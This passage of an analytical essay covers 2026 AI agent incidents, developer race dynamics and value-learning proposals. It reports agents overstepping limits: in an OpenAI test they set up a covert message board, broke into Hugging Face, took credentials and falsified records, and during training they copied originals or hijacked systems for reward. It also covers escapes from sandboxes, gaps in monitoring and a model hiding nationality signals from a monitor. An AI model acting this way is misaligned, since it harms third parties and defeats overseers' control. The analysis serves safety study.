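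The largest case began on 7 July, when OpenAI started giving tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test of whether an agent can exploit a particular flaw in a program. Their instructions were to use only that flaw, and OpenAI meant to keep them off the internet and isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them improvised a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved used an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol.

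In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took credentials and some private data, parts of which they put in public repositories.

OpenAI concluded that the agents' motive was to find solutions to their tasks, while METR thinks it was mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked. The two accounts overlap a good deal. METR had AI systems classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak, and they classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as seeking solutions or records of other attempts. METR did not have time to check these classifications carefully.

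On either account, the agents were trying to get a passing score. They could already have had one, because within hours of setting up the board they had worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks. They did not submit those answers, because they believed the scorer would read the record of their work and reject an answer obtained the wrong way, though OpenAI had no such check.

The agents' fear of this check is good evidence that they understood the limit, since agents that did not know what the evaluators wanted would have had little to hide. METR also found that they recognized the attack as out of scope and unethical, and that at least a fifth were interested in falsifying the records of their own actions. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained some falsified actions, though all those METR found were small experiments. Teaching the agents more about the limit would probably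 not have prevented the attack.

### What an impossible task teaches

These agents kept going where others had stopped, possibly because training had rewarded them for it. When OpenAI reviewed the models' training, it found that one agent, which had to recreate a program without seeing the original, got access to the original, copied it and was rewarded. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular time on a site with no control for setting it. It took over parts of the computer it was not supposed to touch, changed the time and was also rewarded. This kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model.

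Because reinforcement learning strengthens the behavior in a model's above-average attempts, a few broken tasks could have this effect. If a model makes eight attempts at a task with no legitimate solution, and seven fail honestly and score 0 while one cheats and scores 1, the model can learn only to cheat. If none cheats, the model learns nothing, even if one attempt correctly reports that the task is impossible. OpenAI tries to repair broken tasks, but says it is hard to ensure that every problem in such large training runs can be solved as intended.

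ExploitGym then gave the agents many more tasks of this kind. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved in OpenAI's own tests. Those 198 were 22 percent of the total but 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents that could work for longer were also more likely to take part.

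The formula in the first section assumes that every action has the same small chance of going wrong. In this case, the chance seems to have risen sharply once the agent ran out of legitimate approaches. That makes long runs more dangerous than the formula suggests, but it also means developers could reduce the risk without relying on value learning. They could reward an agent for reporting that it is stuck, or stop the run when it makes no progress.

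The evidence about training comes almost entirely from OpenAI. METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose, and The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to examine whether such behaviour can be traced to particular training runs. The rise in probing during training could also mean that the model was simply getting better at it, so the trend alone does not prove that the rewards were responsible.

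### The case for blaming the tests

Many of the same facts support a less worrying interpretation. The testers had asked agents to hack, removed the filters that normally stop them from hacking, and failed to contain them. Anthropic considers its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than an alignment failure (a harness is the software that connects a model to its tools). OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack "an outlier scenario" that required a combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. But in its public summary, OpenAI describes the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

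Better security would have limited the damage. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity, which they traced to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. The agents later crashed an internal system, which OpenAI took offline on 5 July. The company resumed the tests two days later.

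Hugging Face did not see malice in the attack. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). But an agent can do harm in pursuit of a score without malice. Poor containment explains how the agents reached Hugging Face, but not why hundreds of them joined an attack they knew was out of scope, or why Opus 4.7 continued after recognizing a real company.

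The two explanations are also related. OpenAI's agents were already leaving each other messages and getting onto the internet during training in May. Weak containment in training let forbidden methods succeed, which meant they could earn rewards. Tighter containment at that stage would have protected outsiders and kept the agents from learning some of the behavior that made the later attack more likely.

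### Whether any agent looked beyond its task

None of these cases is good evidence of a long goal horizon. Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and AISI concluded that its agents were trying to solve the challenge they were given.

The message board is the most interesting possible exception. METR found that some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information that could help others cheat. One agreed to do this when others urged it to, while it still had a very large budget for further work. This resembles the behavior proposed earlier as a test for goals that nobody assigned, in which an agent accepts a low score now to make later tasks easier.

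However, many of these agents, including that one, believed they had already spoiled their chances of passing. OpenAI had also trained its models to collaborate, so they may have treated requests from other agents as instructions. The benefits were also due within hours or days. The episode therefore suggests that an agent can serve an aim beyond its own score, but it provides little evidence about aims that last for years.

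### How much carries over to ordinary use

None of the rates above applies to ordinary customers, who seldom ask an agent to break into anything. Anthropic's rate of one in 23,500 is for break-ins during hacking tests, and AISI's 10 runs in 122 come from one challenge that was sometimes harder than intended. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not succeed without going out of bounds.

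They do, however, give agents tasks that cannot be done, often because a file is missing or a password has expired. In one of the earliest incidents in OpenAI's report, during training in May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked documents that it could not open. It tried and failed to break into an internal system to get online, though nobody had asked it to hack anything.

Customers also get safeguards that the test agents lacked. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its production software and standing instructions could reduce the tendency to attack out-of-scope infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The number of remaining cases depends on the starting rate and the number of jobs. If agents overstepped in 5 percent of runs without safeguards, a hundredfold reduction would leave 500 cases per million runs. The number in everyday work could be far lower, since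 most jobs give an agent no reason to attack anything.

OpenAI's long-running model is a closer comparison, because employees were using it for their own work. OpenAI paused access, added a monitor that follows a whole run instead of judging each action separately, and replayed some of the earlier failures. The monitor and other new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model tried, without good reason, to access other employees' computing environments. OpenAI reported no serious evasion of safeguards in the several weeks after it restored access.

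It is also unclear whether newer models are better behaved. The newest of Anthropic's three models was the only one to stop by itself, but Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from so few cases. By contrast, OpenAI reports that its earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, while the long-running model often kept trying to get around it. That was before OpenAI gave the model further training and added the new safeguards.

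After the OpenAI and Anthropic disclosures, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two cases "do not establish an industry pattern". AISI's report added a third organization, but AISI likewise saw no clear indication of similar activity outside tests. That is only mildly reassuring, because victims may not notice an intrusion. Of the three organizations that Claude models broke into, Anthropic had reached two by the time it published its findings, and neither had detected the intrusion.

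## 2026: whether developers hold back when rivals do not

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had reason to slow down and repair its safeguards, but its rivals could use the time to overtake it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this kind of dilemma mathematically. In the model, even a developer that would prefer to be careful may take large risks, because it could otherwise lose to a less careful rival.

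### The race model

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works as intended.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity toward the rival. If *e* is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

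Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the second team can win only by going below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth just under *s* − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The second team will therefore undercut the leader if

*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

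So the leader can maintain a safety level of Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the level is 0.4, which leaves a 60 percent risk of disaster. If the leader tried 0.7 instead, the second team could win with a safety level just under 0.5. That would be worth almost 0.5 to the second team, compared with 0.35 for staying behind. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

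They also calculated the average risk when each team's capability is random, with every value between 0 and *µ* equally likely. A high *µ* means that skill matters much more than cutting corners. The table shows the results of their formulas for *µ* = 1 and *e* = 0.5.

| What each team knows | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
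| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams usually increases the danger, partly because the best two are then likely to be closer in capability. But it can reduce the danger when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability. With *µ* = 5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3 percent to 1.3 percent, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

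Information can also increase the risk. A team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close, has a reason to cut corners that it didn't have before. Whether teams should reveal their capabilities to one another depends on the other conditions. Doing so lowers the risk in the cases shown in the table, but raises it from 33 to 42 percent with two teams, *µ* = 2 and an enmity of 1.

### What the model leaves out

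The teams race only once, whereas AI companies release new models every few months and can respond to what their rivals did last time. Suppose two companies each gain 3 per round if both hold back and 1 if neither does. A company that stops holding back while its rival still does gains 5 in that round, but only 1 in every later round because the rival stops too. Holding back is then the better choice if the chance of another round is above 50 percent. Companies that think the next model could decide the race have much less reason to hold back.

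The model also has no regulator, an omission one reader raised in an online discussion of the paper, *AI arms race*. Suppose a law in the two-team example forbids any safety level below 0.5. The second team cannot go below that, so the leader wins with any level up to 0.7, and the risk falls from 60 to 30 percent. The leader ends up safer than the law requires because it can use its whole lead for safety. The law has this effect only if it binds both teams.

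Another comment in the discussion was that developers need some kinds of safety to make their systems effective in the real world. If so, safety may attract customers as well as slow development. Suppose the extra customers offset half of the disadvantage that safety creates in the race. The second team then has to cut its safety twice as far to overcome the same lead, and the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.8 instead of 0.4. If the extra customers offset the whole disadvantage, no team would gain by cutting safety.

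A good reputation may also help a company recruit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few such conversations. He calls this a "Race to the Top", though he accepts that the race to the bottom is also "very real".

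The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that job candidates may praise whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear. His bigger objection is that Anthropic has to compete on capability to lead on safety, which pushes its rivals to compete on both. Amodei grants that being ahead speeds up the field. A company that improves everyone's precautions by 10 percent but brings dangerous models forward by a year may do more harm than good.

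### The pressure not to slow down alone

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and press reports said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. The reported position closely resembles the race model, in which a team's caution depends on its lead.

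The White House seemed unlikely to support a rule that would slow all developers. In late September President Trump said the United States would not put the brakes on AI and promised never to "stifle" it.

In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies said that every company and country faces "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. These employees have an interest in rules that also bind their competitors, but they are well placed to know what their companies fear.

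By August several companies seemed to be slowing anyway. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) compared the situation to a yellow flag in Formula 1, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. Drivers who slow down can expect to keep their places because officials penalize anyone who takes advantage. Siegler noted that AI developers had no formal agreement to slow down.

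### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI slowed down twice in two months. In August, after the Hugging Face attack, it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to release. It also kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Smaller-scale training and evaluations continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Pachocki also spoke of an urgent need to prepare for the same kind of development outside OpenAI, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

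On 12 September Amodei published the first part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, that democratic governments and the industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for anyone else. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg was less enthusiastic, implying a few days later that the industry did not need to slow down together, though he also mentioned that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

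A company can endorse a slower pace without sacrificing anything until it has to act on it. OpenAI paused a second time eight days after the essay, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. This time OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models altogether. It restarted on 1 October, 11 days later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

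During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its research systems. The agents found unknown software flaws that let them escape their restricted environments and reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed these before it restarted. In a separate pilot review, METR and Redwood Research, another group that studies AI safety, found a weakness that could have let agents take hundreds of actions unmonitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it has patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but that the two groups had not verified this.

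OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Press reports said the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cites the decision as an example of holding a model back to meet safety standards. It adds that the company now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and that such requirements slow its releases. But OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers waited only weeks for a new flagship.

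A one-off race between closely matched rivals should not produce pauses like these. OpenAI had no agreement with its competitors and, by its own account, no large lead over them. Most likely, its interests differ from those of a team in the model. Its agents had broken into another company, and a second such attack could have brought lawsuits, stricter laws and lost customers. Competition may still have kept the pauses short, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how long it would have stopped without rivals.

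### The accord and the talks with China

On 29 September, the day he promised never to stifle AI, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

In the race model, a promise like this changes nothing unless breaking it has consequences for the company. An auditor could create them by making it harder to cut corners secretly, since customers, employees and politicians could then react. But the accord doesn't limit how fast companies develop models, so a company can comply in full and train its next model as fast as before.

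Developers have also found it harder to give evaluators access than to promise it. thezvi writes that Anthropic and OpenAI have given evaluators some access, but not to everything an employee can see, because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. Competition is part of the reason, since a developer that feared no rivals would have less need for secrecy.

The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks, with the next exchange due by November. Warnings about accidents could help both countries avoid repeating them, and might keep one government from mistaking an accident for an attack. The warnings could also reduce enmity, which lowers the risk in every version of the race model. But the channel does not require either country to slow down.

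In October Altman told OpenAI's staff about three proposals the industry had discussed for developing AI safely, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. In one, a single company "melts everyone else's GPUs" (the processors that run AI models), which is the winner-takes-all ending the race model assumes. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, rejects the idea of a race with one winner and calls for many successful companies under common safety standards.

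In the same statement, OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost" and that it makes important safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. To help create a shared measure, it published its record on perplexity, a metric of how well a model predicts text. It wants developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before they pass successive thresholds of capability. But publishing perplexity shows rivals how capable OpenAI's models are, without showing OpenAI what precautions its rivals take. In the race model, revealing capability can make matters better or worse. Cooperation in a repeated race depends instead on knowing that rivals are keeping their promises.

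### Anthropic's six weeks

A few hours before OpenAI's statement, Amodei published the second part of his essay and announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining of its next model (the stage when it learns to predict text) from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted better alignment and better security for the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that a thief would need in order to copy the model.

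*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's argument that six weeks is a lot when leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. As a rough estimate, using METR's latest doubling time for task horizons of 3.6 months, a company six weeks behind would have a task horizon about 23 percent shorter than it would otherwise have had. For OpenAI's 11 days, the figure is about 7 percent. Both are probably overestimates, because neither company stopped all its research.

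Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to security, safeguards and related work, and more than 100 others were following, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The company stopped using each new frontier model for research on future models during its first 14 days, with an exception for safety research. Amodei wants Congress to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days, so that people have time to study a model before it helps build the next one.

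Outsiders cannot check much of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see the day pretraining starts, and that Anthropic alone decides which research counts as safety work. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. One good reason to think the delay is real is that Anthropic had already disclosed it on 26 October in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk.

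The prospectus described the delay as a risk to investors and warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". The shares still rose about 7 percent on the day of Amodei's essay. Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise does not prove that investors liked the delay, but there was no sign that the delay hurt the share price much.

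Even a sincere developer may not want to hold back much more unless its rivals do too. Another commenter, RogerDearnaley, imagined a company that sees an 80 percent chance of a good outcome if it builds advanced AI quickly and 60 percent if a rival does. Stopping would then be worse for the world as well as for the company, unless the rivals also stopped. The reasoning is valid, but every developer that considers itself the most careful can use it, and most of them must be wrong about that. A third commenter expected Anthropic to keep its word unless superintelligence was only a few months away. Cooperation is also most fragile at that point, because the race is no longer a repeated one.

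### Whether rivals gained

Google is the obvious candidate for a rival that is not holding back. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a post about the backlash to Amodei's proposals. Google claimed that the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked first on an index of coding agents. thezvi's *AI #196* found that early users were remarkably positive about it.

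But developers plan such models long before they release them, and Google would probably have launched all four even if OpenAI and Anthropic had never paused. Nobody has shown that customers moved to Gemini because a rival's model was late, so it is not established that Google gained. The rivals also kept releasing products. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models on 9 November, well before the delayed model could have been ready. If Anthropic loses customers because of the delay, it will lose them in 2027.

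By Amodei's account, an earlier delay set Anthropic back more. Tech Trenches quotes an October post in which he said Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If that is right, a leader can give up part of its lead to be cautious and still stay ahead, as the race model also predicts.

China differs from other rivals because its companies learn so much from American ones. They train on the output of US models, copy methods that US companies have already proved, and sometimes obtain secrets. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is 6 to 7 months behind the United States, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow. A leader's caution therefore affects the capability of a team that depends on following it, contrary to what the race model assumes.

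The effect depends on what the leader delays. If US companies finish their models but hold them for an extra six months of testing, Chinese companies have six months' less new material to learn from, so the gap may hardly change. Limits on computing power, or on using AI to automate research, slow US progress itself. ChinaTalk expects such limits to shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it. These are only estimates, since nobody has tried a slowdown at that scale. They also offer OpenAI little reassurance about Google, which is much closer behind and has far less need to copy.

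### Whether competition rewards value learning

In the race model, all safety has the same cost and customers don't value it. A developer deciding whether to spend another two weeks on value learning also has to consider the sales that work could add. Suppose its new agent would earn the same amount each week until a successor replaced it 20 weeks after the planned release. A two-week delay pays for itself if the improvement raises sales by more than 2/18, or 11 percent, over the remaining 18 weeks. If rivals' releases cut the agent's useful life to 10 weeks, the improvement has to raise sales by more than 25 percent over the remaining eight. Competition therefore raises the sales increase needed to justify a delay, even when customers value the improvement.

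Developers still have a commercial reason to fund value learning that serves their customers, but less reason to protect anybody else. Many customers would have noticed GPT-6.1 Astra's reported fault, going beyond what it was authorized to do, so shelving the model may have been good for OpenAI's business as well as for everyone else. But customers can reward only what they notice, so competition favours improvements that show up quickly over those that prevent a disaster that would happen once in a million runs.

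If Anthropic publishes a better way to teach agents what people want, its rivals can use the method without paying for the research. Being careful then takes fewer resources across the industry, which in the race model lets the leader be more careful. But Anthropic gets a better reputation and no lasting lead, so it may do less of this work than everyone would like.

The pauses of 2026 are weaker evidence about value learning than about safety in general, because the companies spent much of the time on security. OpenAI tightened its networks and monitoring. Anthropic fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and moved sensitive training to isolated computers. These measures keep an agent from doing damage, or a thief from stealing it, whether or not the agent understands what people want. Anthropic gave alignment as one reason for its delay but has not said how much of the six weeks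 it spent on alignment.

A better test would be whether a developer gives up sales to fix a fault its customers don't mind. Anthropic came close in November, when it stopped the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse more reliably. Misuse is similar to such a fault because the customers responsible usually get what they wanted, while other people are harmed.

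## How much sooner better value learning is needed

Estimating how much sooner people need better value learning is easier with a deadline to measure against. A natural choice is the time when an unattended agent's errors about what people want start to cause greater losses than affordable checks can prevent. Since some errors get past any check, a practical test is whether the losses from the remaining errors plus the cost of the checks exceed the value of the agent's work.

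Suppose an agent does jobs worth $1,000 each, misjudges its user in 2 percent of them and does $20,000 of damage each time. The expected damage is $400 per job. A $100 check that catches three-quarters of the misjudgements cuts this to $100, so each job still brings in $800. Now suppose the jobs are ten times as long and worth ten times as much, and the damage from a misjudgement is also ten times as large. The chance of at least one misjudgement rises to about 18 percent, and the expected damage to about $36,600 per job. If $1,000 of checking still catches three-quarters of the misjudgements, about $9,100 of expected damage remains, and the owner loses about $150 per job. Halving the original 2 percent misjudgement rate would turn that loss into a gain of about $4,200.

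The deadline therefore differs between kinds of work, and the owner may not notice when it passes. If other people bear nine-tenths of the damage from the longer jobs, the owner still makes about $8,100 from each and has no financial reason to stop.

### How pressure changes the timing

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that economic and military competition produces more advanced AI systems and also selects for more autonomous ones. Either effect means better value learning is needed sooner. If task horizons double every four months instead of every seven, AI systems reach any given horizon in 43 percent less time. Autonomy can also grow without any gain in capability. Experienced users of Claude Code let it run without approvals in about twice the share of sessions that new users did, which roughly doubles the opportunities for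 unsupervised mistakes even if the model is the same.

Competition also affects when better methods will be ready. Developers in a hurry leave less time for safety research, but customers who want reliable agents pay for some of that research.

These effects can cancel out. Suppose the deadline is 36 months away and researchers need 30 months, leaving six to spare. If competition brings the deadline forward by ten months and delays the research by three, the methods will be ready seven months late. If customers' money then speeds up the research by eight months, they will be ready a month early. Nobody has measured these quantities for real agents. Competition is most likely to leave value learning late where the harm falls on somebody other than the customer.

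### When agents might do a month's work

A 160-hour task is about a month's full-time work for a person. In March 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had a 50 percent task horizon of at least 16 hours on METR's tests and an 80 percent horizon of about three hours. Going from 16 hours to 160 takes about 3.3 doublings (log₂(10)). In *A Safety Case for the Scientist AI*, Bengio (2025) cited METR's doubling time of seven months and a possible acceleration to four months, and extrapolated to human level within five years. The table applies both rates to the 160-hour task.

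| Starting point in March 2026 | Doublings needed | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon of 16 hours | 3.3 | 13 months (April 2027) | 23 months (February 2028) |
| 80% horizon of 3 hours | 5.7 | 23 months (February 2028) | 40 months (July 2029) |

Later evidence fits the faster rate better. A time horizon of 16 hours in March would have grown to about 45 hours by September at the faster rate, and about 29 at the slower one. METR's November update put GPT-6 Astra, released in September, at about a working week. The match may be partly luck, because 16 hours was a lower bound and METR had changed its tasks.

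OpenAI's figures on its own research suggest a very different date. The rough calculation in an earlier section put the 80 percent horizon on that research at 13 minutes in March and 16 minutes in October. At that growth rate, it would take about 18 years to reach 160 hours. Two rough estimates are not enough for a forecast, but they show how much the date depends on whose tasks are measured.

METR's tasks mainly measure skill, so none of these dates is the deadline for better value learning. An agent might finish a month's worth of well-specified programming in a day and face hardly any choices about what its user wants. Another might work for only an hour but finish by emailing every customer. The time horizon also leaves out how often the owner checks the agent's work and how much harm a mistake would do.

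Some work may already need better value learning. After Claude models broke into three organizations, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not indicated misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking task with no permitted solution. It also found that the biased reasoning involved had become less common in its production models over time. Better checks and training can therefore delay the need for better value learning, at least for known failures.

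### Ambitious value learning

The best reason to want ambitious value learning early is that people may be unable to correct an agent after switching it on. Bengio and colleagues warn that a powerful planner could turn a small ambiguity in its instructions into a disaster. They also expect any bargain between people and a self-preserving AI to last only until the AI can win without it. An agent that nobody can correct needs the right long-term aims from the start. Nobody knows how long the research would take, so starting it only when such agents are close could be too late.

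The main objection is that people do not have to build agents they cannot correct. Bengio and colleagues themselves would rather avoid building them. Developers also cannot tell whether ambitious value learning has worked. A customer can say whether an agent repaired a program, but no comparable data show whether it would run a country well in 50 years.

The pressures described earlier make better value learning only slightly more urgent. Customers and armed forces are asking for longer unattended runs, but these mostly end within days, and few of them want an agent to pursue its own idea of the good for decades. Better value learning would become more urgent if agents took over designing their successors, because a mistake about long-term aims could then carry over from one model to the next.

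### Narrow learning with people checking

Learning the user's aims for a job may be enough for agents that do the job and stop, provided they ask when a question is worth the delay. The market mostly rewards agents of this kind. The incidents of 2026 also partly support this view, because several agents broke limits that any new employee would have understood. A deeper theory of human values would have made little difference in those cases.

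People become worse at checking work as it becomes harder to understand. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, illustrates this with AlphaGo's "Move 37", which top players first took for a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. Go has an exact definition of winning, so the players eventually found out that the move was good. A strange business strategy might also be brilliant, or it might exploit a fault in how the company measures success, and a reviewer may be unable to tell which. Narrow learning with checks is a good answer as long as reviewers can understand what they are approving.

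### Rewarding one step at a time

MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", tries to keep agents within what reviewers can follow. Instead of the total reward over a whole task, it trains an agent to maximize only

*r*ᴵ + *r*ᴬ,

where *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward for an action and *r*ᴬ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still carry out long plans, but training strengthens only steps that look sensible to the overseer at the time.

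Suppose a coding agent first writes tests and then writes a program to pass them. Thorough tests get 0.9 from the overseer and lead to a program that scores 0.6. Trivial tests get 0.8 and lead to a program that scores 1. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the first step on the total reward, which is 1.5 for thorough tests and 1.8 for trivial ones, so it favours trivial tests. MONA trains that step only on the overseer's score for the tests, so it favours thorough ones.

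Farquhar and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained a small Gemini model on such a task. With ordinary training, the model wrote correct but very easy tests and then poor programs that passed them. With MONA, it got a lower measured score, but its programs did better on hidden tests.

In a second experiment, the model had to rewrite loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decide on them using only the rewritten text. The researchers set up the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70 percent of the time. The ordinarily trained model learned to signal nationality through its tone, describing an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than those of an otherwise identical Welsh applicant. A monitor that checked for mentions of nationality caught almost none of this. The MONA model scored about as well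 as is possible without knowing the nationality.

With MONA, the overseer has to judge the plan without seeing how it turns out. This rules out much of the feedback that makes training on real tasks so effective, and a system trained with MONA would probably never have discovered Move 37. But when the researchers based approval on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model made from the rewritten text, the hidden signals came back. MONA also does nothing to prevent cheating that takes only one step.

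Developers can compromise by having the agent optimize over the next *M* steps and rely on approval beyond that. In a simple simulated world where an agent could block a camera to score twice, looking further ahead tended to improve performance but made cheating more likely. A company under competitive pressure would be tempted to keep raising *M*.

In January 2025 Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because those systems could do only limited harm. The case for using it looks stronger since the attack on Hugging Face, where agents took many steps to learn about a scorer. But two of the paper's three experiments had only two steps, and the third used a toy world. MONA also still relies on an overseer to know what people want. The overseer applies that knowledge during training, so customers don't face the delay of approving each step later.

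### Predictors instead of agents

Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, wants to build AI without goals. His proposed "Scientist AI" estimates how likely a statement is to be true and takes no actions. Its training data would distinguish "someone said X" from "X is true". When people say the Earth is flat, for example, the system should look for the best explanation of why they say so, which is probably not that the Earth is flat. Training would reward it only for explaining data it already has, never for what happens after it gives an answer. It would then have no reason to manipulate people or make the world easier to predict.

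*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) gives a mathematical argument that, under certain assumptions, training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio helps run, explains in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) that serious harm would require coordinated dishonesty across many answers, and that the training penalizes the inaccuracy this would involve. LawZero says the argument does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or agents built on top of the predictor.

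Bengio accepted in an April 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization with a podcast, that most buyers want agents. His first answer is to use the predictor as a guardrail, which blocks an agent's action if the estimated probability of harm is too high. How much human time this takes depends heavily on false alarms. If the guardrail stops 1 percent of harmless actions, an agent that takes 1,000 actions will be stopped about ten times. If each review takes ten minutes, someone will spend about an hour and 40 minutes on reviews in each run.

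Bengio's second answer is to build an agent by asking the predictor which action would achieve the user's goal without breaking a safety rule. He believes this can keep the guarantees, and that more careful reasoning might even make such agents more capable than current ones. But the guarantees require training a model from scratch, and LawZero had raised only about $35 million. Anthropic's leaders had reportedly discussed spending almost 30 times as much in one year on simulated workplaces alone. Wiblin, who conducted the interview, says critics worry that Scientist AI will arrive too late to matter. Bengio expects to reuse most existing training techniques, and LawZero is working on the guardrail and the longer-term design at the same time so that something is ready whenever people need it.

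Scientist AI would do more to keep a system from acquiring its own goals than to remove the need for it to learn people's goals. Bengio notes that questions such as what people want usually have no verified answer to train on, only things people have said. The predictor would have to infer what people want from what they say, which is itself a form of value learning. A guardrail needs the same knowledge to judge whether deleting a company's old records is harmful or what the company asked for.

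### AI systems as alignment researchers

If AI can speed up the development of agents, it might speed up alignment research too. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* asked whether language models could help align themselves. In August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, reported encouraging test results.

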